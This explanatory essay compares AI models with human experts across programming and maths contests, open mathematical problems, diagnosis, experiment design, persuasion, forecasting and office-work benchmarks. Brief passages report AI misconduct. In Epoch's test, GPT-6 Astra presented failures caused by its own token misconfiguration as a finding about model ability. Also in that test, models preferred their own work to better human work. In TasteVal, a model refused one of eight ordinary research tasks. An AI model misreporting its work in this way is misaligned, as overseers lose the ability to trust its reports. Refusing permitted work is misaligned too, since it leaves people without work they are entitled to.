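The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) allows a nearly fair comparison between AI models and human programmers. University teams have five hours to write programs for a set of new problems, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests. In the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system had the same problems, time limit and kind of judge as the teams. It solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

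Other conditions differed. A human team is three students sharing one computer. OpenAI entered a group of models, in which GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate programs and the experimental model chose which to submit. By OpenAI's account, the first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Human teams can also resubmit, with a time penalty, but three students can't write dozens of versions of a program at once and submit the most promising.

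The system also beat the best human team by a single problem. That is strong evidence that it was at the level of the best student teams, but weak evidence that it would beat them again on another 12 problems. Google's entry in the same contest solved 10, one fewer than the best human team.

The contest also covers only a narrow part of programming. Its problems are fully specified, and the judge reports immediately whether a program is correct. Bug reports for real software are often vague, and in Mehta's experiments, agents confidently fixed the wrong thing when they misread a report.

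The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days. Graders award up to seven points for each written proof, for a maximum of 42. Systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks on the 2026 problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the two systems outperformed about 99% of the contestants and tied with the other seven. The exam can't show whether the systems are better than those seven, because all of them reached the maximum score, or better than professional mathematicians, because none took part.

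The human results include all 666 students, even those who did badly, whereas a company can see its AI system's score before deciding whether to announce it. Two perfect scores therefore show how well the best systems did, but not how well AI systems did on average.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has research-level problems whose answers are known to their authors but not public. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

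The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 48 problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, a revised version from June 2026 has 43, two of them public, and the main scores are based on the 41 private ones. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. With one failure in 41 tries, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 11%, so the score is consistent with GPT-6 Astra failing one in ten new problems of the same kind.

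A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them, even if they haven't mastered the subject. A low score can also understate what a model can do. In the early results, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, so it could solve at least eight.

OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark might also have inflated its scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. If its models had learned those answers, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch held back. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the 28, solving 25% of them and 55% of the 20, though the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that access didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but it is only indirect evidence about later models and the revised problems.

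The technology company noze reports in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version may be harder. But if the model saw published accounts of the old vulnerabilities in training, its original score partly measured memory.

A program marks the answers to FrontierMath, so most problems ask for a number or something similar. An early objection was that a solver can sometimes spot a pattern and get the right number without being able to prove it. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% with tools, but judges the model worse at competition proofs than the writer was in ninth grade. The objection was reasonable for o3-mini, but it is much weaker now that models prove theorems nobody had proved before.

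Any comparison with professional mathematicians is partly guesswork. Each problem's author can solve it, but would probably fail most of the problems from other fields if given only a few hours. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably has a wider range than any one mathematician. But a score against an answer key doesn't measure how the model compares with mathematicians, and a team with a specialist for each field and plenty of time might do as well.

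### Results that nobody had reached

An open problem provides a kind of human baseline, because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed. The baseline is more demanding when more people have tried and for longer. It is extremely demanding for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

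Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude on November 20, 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over several months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that a leading mathematician and a model can together outperform everyone who had tried before, but not what Claude would have done alone or with a less skilled partner.

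The proof is a library of 17 million lines of code in the proof assistant Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge published no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
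2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is that same statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

These checks show whether the proof is correct, but not why it works. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so mathematicians accepted the theorem before any of them could have read the whole argument.

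People contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in that algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

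OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people have understood the result as well as checked it. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

A Claude model took under half an hour to find the origin of the "seed" numbers used in widely adopted American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human searchers had followed an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) shows that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's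 clock.

People contributed little more than the question, but the way they asked it may have mattered. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the phrase theory. The model may therefore have avoided a false theory that had misled people for years, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage was skill. Anyone can check the answer by running the generator and comparing its output with the seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong theory would match a given seed by chance about once in 10⁴⁸ tries. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

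Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, also found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, a clear confirmation of the weakness by experts.

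Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, while the model found it in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing. The conditions were far from equal, however. A two-year review period isn't two years of full-time work, and few reviewers have $100,000 to spend on one scheme. The researcher's knowledge may also have helped the model.

### Counting the failures

A solved open problem shows what a model can do at its best. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds unless the developer also reports failed attempts, because a model that solves one problem in two can produce the same headline as a model that solves one in 10,000.

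OpenAI has published the most useful count. It gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, 2026, released 722 papers on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% had a complete Lean proof. The table restates these percentages as shares of all the problems the model tried.

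| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published result of any kind | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | 234 | 6% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

A model can outperform experts by a wide margin on tasks where it nearly always fails. The success rates of 6% and 9% are for problems that specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems would probably solve almost none.

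The rate depends heavily on which problems are counted. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The average also does not show differences in effort. The release's most celebrated result, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably used far more computing.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one paper, but the other two relied on its construction. By October 10, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also warned at the time that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. Three withdrawals out of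 722 papers is a very low error rate, but it may be an underestimate because readers had only had four days to check the papers.

The 9% also doesn't show what the model did with the problems it didn't solve. It might have reported failure on most of them, or it might have produced thousands of false proofs that OpenAI filtered out. A model that produced so many false proofs would be much less useful to a mathematician who didn't have a good filter.

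A small test called First Proof measured this directly. Mathematicians chose ten research-level problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not published. When they tried several AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, an error rate of 80%, according to The Sociable. Those systems date from early 2026, and ten problems are too few for a precise rate, but the test shows how much counting false proofs can change the assessment of a model.

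OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company also ran an internal model on the full set. The Sociable adds that human experts worked alongside the models, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. It also reports that mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of six proposed proofs. Testing a fixed set of problems makes every failure visible, but human help makes it harder to tell whether the successes were the model's own.

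Individual accounts of failure are rarer, but one exists for the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, an internal Claude model tried to prove it and failed, though Anthropic published a new partial result from the attempt. All 650 ideas from the first of two working sessions failed. *Scientific American* headlined its report *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. About three months later, in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. The proof showed that Claude could do more with an expert's guidance than the August attempt suggested, but anyone who judges Claude by the proof alone will overestimate how often such attempts succeed.

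Outsiders can't measure these rates while the models are private. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but continues to run such tests. Until independent researchers can test the same models on open problems they choose, the success rates will depend on which problems the company picks and how it counts successes.

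### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

People and models have competed to find elliptic curves of high rank, and the competition shows both an advantage and a limit. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution in fractions, *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1, and mathematicians compete to find curves with much higher ranks.

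The last human advance, to a rank of at least 29, took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude then beat the record in days, finding curves of rank at least 30 and 31. By November 2026, the record was a rank of at least 32.

The task suits a model that often fails, because only the best result counts and a computer can check it. If a search finds 32 points on a curve, a computer can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent, which proves that the rank is at least 32.

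*Quanta Magazine*, though, titled its account *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The record-breaking searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and so far the models have outperformed people only at searching with it. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow forever or stop at some maximum. Settling the question will take a new argument, because more records can't prove that ranks grow forever. A curve of rank 32 shows only that the maximum, if there is one, is at least 32.

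## Models and experts in medicine, research, persuasion, forecasting and office work

Most work in medicine, research and offices can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. People have to judge it, so the result of a comparison between models and experts can depend on who the judges are and what they count as a success.

### Diagnosing patients

In most medical comparisons, doctors grade the answers against a known diagnosis. Early results were poor. When researchers at Cohen Children's Medical Center gave ChatGPT 100 pediatric cases, it got more than 80 wrong, according to Axios' *ChatGPT had a high error rate for pediatric cases* (2024). A later meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, AI models diagnosed about as accurately as doctors still in training and considerably less accurately than experts, according to Grawitch's *AI Performs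 Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right* (2026). That average combines strong and weak models, most of them now long out of date.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models from late 2024. *Science* published the final version in April 2026, when both models were more than a year old.

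One of their experiments used 79 real patients, chosen at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. For three points in each visit, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) listed the likely diagnoses from the information available at that point. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

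| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The triage figures in the final version are slightly different, at 67.1% for o1 and 55.3% and 50% for the physicians, according to the magazine Reason.

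The model's lead was largest at triage, when doctors know the least about a patient. At admission it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients out of 79, which could easily be chance. Two physicians are far too few to represent the profession. Nobody treated a patient on the model's advice, so the experiment can't show whether patients would have done better, and Brodeur and colleagues call for trials to test this. They also point out that naming the disease is often less important to emergency doctors than deciding how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately.

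The gaps were larger on written cases. Five of these asked what to do next for a patient, and physicians graded the answers using a scoring guide that experts had agreed on. The median score was 86% for o1-preview, 34% for physicians with their usual reference sources, and 41% for physicians who could also use the older GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

Another 20 cases tested how well the model and doctors explained their reasoning. The model got a perfect mark on 78 of 80 responses, attending physicians on 28 and doctors in training on 16. But the scale grades what the writer documents, so it favors a model that writes out every step over a doctor who reasons well but writes little.

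Brodeur and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the model as superhuman in every experiment. On six diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual resources, but six cases were too few to rule out chance. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that are most harmful to miss.

A stricter grading rule can make similar performance look much worse. On 143 published hospital cases, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 52% of the time. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, and every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing possible diagnoses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*.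 The researchers counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure. A list that names the right disease but leaves out a plausible alternative could therefore succeed in the first study and fail in the second.

### Nearly always right and occasionally dangerous

Models can also give harmful advice in answers that graders count as correct. Yesil (2026), in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, reports on a test in which models answered parents' questions about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The two overlap, since a child who can't see the board may seem inattentive. The researchers screened ten model families, then tested the best four, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, more thoroughly. Two clinicians graded the responses without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

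On standard questions, 477 of 480 responses pointed the parent in the right direction, but eight contained a critical safety failure. Only three responses pointed the wrong way, so at least five of the eight unsafe ones must have counted as correct.

On more complex scenarios, 339 of 360 responses were correct and 13 were unsafe. The researchers designed a third of the prompts to make risky advice more likely. Nine of the 120 responses to those prompts were unsafe (7.5%), compared with four of the other 240 (1.7%).

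All eight unsafe responses to the standard questions came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 unsafe responses to the complex scenarios came from two of those scenarios. The risk is therefore much higher than the average for a parent who asks one of those questions and almost zero for most others. With so few groups, the researchers couldn't tell which of the four models was safest.

Pressure from the user can cause errors too. *When conviction outpaces evidence* tested three models on invented conversations with adults who suspected that they had ADHD. The models went beyond what the evidence supported in 9.6% of responses when the user supplied more clinical evidence as the conversation went on, and in 22.2% when the user only became more convinced.

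Accurate citations do not guarantee safe advice either. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* examined advice about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, scored perfectly on citation accuracy but produced five of the nine severe safety failures.

### How often professionals make mistakes

Doctors also make mistakes, but few studies measure how many they make in ordinary work. In one that did, 4.6% of 95,582 radiology reports contained at least one error in the text, according to *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026). For example, a report might mention the left knee in one line and the right knee in another.

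The researchers gave radiologists with three to ten years of experience a separate set of reports to check. The radiologists identified and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors and took about a minute per report. Alibaba's Qwen3 model identified 96% and took about six seconds. Its published scores on the full set of reports imply that about one in ten reports it flagged had no error. The model read only the text, so it would miss a report that consistently misdescribed the scan.

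The table compares the error rates of experts and models on the same tasks.

| Task | Experts' error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at emergency triage | 46% and 52% | 34% (o1) |
| Next steps for a patient, share of points lost | 66% | 14% (o1-preview) |
| Finding errors in radiology reports | 33% to 55% | 4% (Qwen3) |

A triage record contains very little information, and a doctor would normally order tests before settling on a diagnosis, so these rates don't mean that doctors are wrong half the time in practice. Even so, perfection is the wrong standard for a medical model, because a hospital that rejects one for missing a third of diagnoses at triage may be relying on doctors who miss half.

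### Designing experiments

Research is harder to judge than diagnosis because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by giving people and models a fixed goal, such as training a better model on a given dataset, and scoring the result on hidden test data. It is designed to measure experimental research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

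The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, only describes experiments. A separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so weak programming skills don't count against the Researcher. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before attempting a task. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

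The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took the full 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert reached that score in 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

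Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for the experts too barely changed the result.

The baseline is easier to beat than "the best of 24 experts" suggests. If each expert attempted only one of the eight tasks, the model had to beat the best of about three people on each task. However, the scoring favors the experts, because the model's figure averages up to six attempts per task, while theirs uses only their best attempt.

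The multiplier is also a poor measure of how much better the model's final results were. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months. One likely reason is that scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

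The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical experiments, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

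Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and found none with a major component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none among the experts' submissions either. The best submissions mostly combined known methods, so TasteVal doesn't show whether models or experts would be better at research that needs a new idea.

### Work at a research organization

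Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work and got a much less favorable result (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to employees.

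Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models tested in November met the full employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

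Some of the mistakes would be serious in any research job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Hong found that models tended to keep their first attempt and preferred their own work to better human work.

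The models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once models can do it, even the best models will fail everything that remains. The result is still informative about the remaining tasks, but it doesn't mean that models can do none of Epoch's work.

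The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test can both be right because the tests measure different things. In TasteVal, a model succeeds if it reaches a given score sooner than an expert, and it can learn from each experiment. In Epoch's test, a model has to produce a complete piece of work that Epoch would accept, without a score to guide it. A report can be better than most people's in several ways and still be unusable because its main finding is wrong.

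Jaffe and Sherburn have some direct evidence that seeing how the work is scored matters. They rewrote four of their tasks to hide the scoring from the Researcher. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and might have done worse without them too.

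Other evidence from Epoch also suggests that models can't yet do a researcher's whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No", based on a separate test called InnovationEval.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by what the audience does, without expert judges. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

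The donation result is more convincing because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning it, but a donation costs them money. Canvassers are also a better baseline here than debate champions, since their job is to raise money from strangers, while debaters train to persuade judges.

A ratio of three doesn't show the absolute size of the effect, since donations could have risen from 1% of people to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Persuasion, unlike diagnosis, can succeed through false claims, so a more persuasive model is not necessarily more reliable. Its mistakes may also do more harm, because more people believe them.

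### Forecasting

Forecasts are easy to grade once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, used here in its simple form, the average squared error. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. It compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.08 if they were 91% sure of every answer, and about 0.10 if they were 89% sure.

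The superforecasters' lead was therefore real but small. A straight-line projection suggested the models would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year. GPT-4.5 is much older than today's frontier models, so the comparison doesn't show who is ahead now.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict the outcome of an experiment, a kind of forecasting that researchers do all the time. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked for the next score. They measured errors relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because identical experiments vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21. The best models' errors were roughly halfway between these two figures.

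No people took part in this test, so it can't show whether models predict experimental results better than scientists do. But the ability is useful to both models and scientists, because predicting a result can save the computing time needed to run the experiment.

### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. Each task is to produce a piece of work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on about 48% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

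The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, shows very different results. It contains 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One involves re-creating a client's engagement ring, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

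The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the model's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's and acceptable to a paying client.

| Remote Labor Index result | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% |
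| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

In late 2025, the best models matched professionals on most GDPval tasks but on only about six of the 240 freelance projects. The two sets of work differ mainly in what they require. A GDPval task supplies the instructions and files for one piece of work, while a freelance project may need several kinds of file that fit together. An animation with a missing scene is useless to the client, however good the rest is. Of the index's early failures, 46% were below professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed, according to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues.

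Blind comparisons also leave out much of a job. An expert comparing two finished reports doesn't see whether the writer asked the client the right questions, noticed that a source was out of date or responded well to criticism. The expert may even prefer a report with a false number in it if the other is badly organized. A model that wins 71% of comparisons could lose the other 29% by a little or a lot, and the difference matters to an employer.

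Fable 5 completed 16% of the projects, or about 39. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists completing whole remote-work projects unassisted among the abilities AI now has. This is accurate for those 39 projects, but a client who handed over a project from the index in July would still usually have been disappointed. The rise from 2.5% in under a year is just as important, and the July figures don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2.

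Meeting every requirement of a task is much harder than meeting most of them. Artificial Analysis tests models on office tasks with thousands of disorganized files and conflicting requests from colleagues. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements of any model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The chance of meeting every requirement falls as the number of requirements grows, just as the chance of completing a long task without error falls as the number of steps grows. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, it would meet all 20 only 12% of the time.

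Test designers also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra leads their own test, GDPx, which concentrates on fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. GDPx is a sensible way to track the best models but a poor way to compare models with workers in general, because it deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

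Another test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, it gives models many files that are irrelevant to the task. Office workers also have to find the relevant files among many others.

### What separates the wins from the losses

Models do best against experts when the task is short and its goal is clear. For example, a model can list possible diagnoses from a patient's record in a single response. A freelance project can take many hours, and agents are less likely to succeed at longer tasks.

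But a clear goal isn't enough by itself. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, the player either wins or loses, but each run is long and an early mistake can ruin it. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20%. Top human players win an estimated 85%. Opus 5.5 also had a clear goal in TasteVal, but a failed experiment only used up some computing time, and the model could submit its best result.

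Models also do worse when the job depends on things that nobody has written down. Epoch's designer knows from experience how much information the organization wants in a chart. Examples convey some of this, but Fable 5.1 got it wrong even with examples. A new employee can ask a colleague or learn from the first rejected draft, but Epoch's test allowed neither. The test fairly measures whether a model can work alone, but it is harsher than what most new employees face.

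A model that makes fewer mistakes than an expert can still do more harm if some of its mistakes are severe. Suppose an expert makes mistakes in 10% of cases, and each does one unit of harm. A model makes mistakes in only 5% of cases, but one in ten of those mistakes does 20 units of harm, while the rest do one unit each. Over 1,000 cases, the expert does 100 units of harm. The model does 145, with 45 units from its ordinary mistakes and 100 from its five severe ones.

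Experts make severe mistakes too, so a real comparison would need to count them for both experts and models, and few of these studies do. Until they do, a hospital has good reason to let a model look for errors in radiology reports, where a false alarm takes a radiologist a minute to dismiss, before it lets one answer parents' questions about medication unsupervised.

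## Why models fail at tasks people find easy

In 2023, researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group two kinds of task and let some of the consultants use GPT-4. The model improved their work on one kind and worsened it on the other, although the two seemed about equally difficult. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". The paper circulated in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

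The jagged frontier is the boundary between what models can and cannot do. It is uneven because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. For example, a model can prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove, then miscount the mugs in a picture.

*Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarizes the experiment with the 758 consultants. On creative tasks, such as planning a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The researchers designed the other task, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, so that the model would fail. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used GPT-4.

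### Measuring the mismatch

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task *i*, they compare the model's score with the human average and divide by the standard deviation among people:

*z*ᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z*ᵢ across tasks, with each *z*ᵢ limited to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A model with the same *z*ᵢ on every task has an index of 0, whether it does better or worse than people.

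Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks, intended only as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above people on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below them on visual puzzles, which gave it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above people on the same tasks, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the example compares the models with experts only on the mathematics, not on the puzzles.

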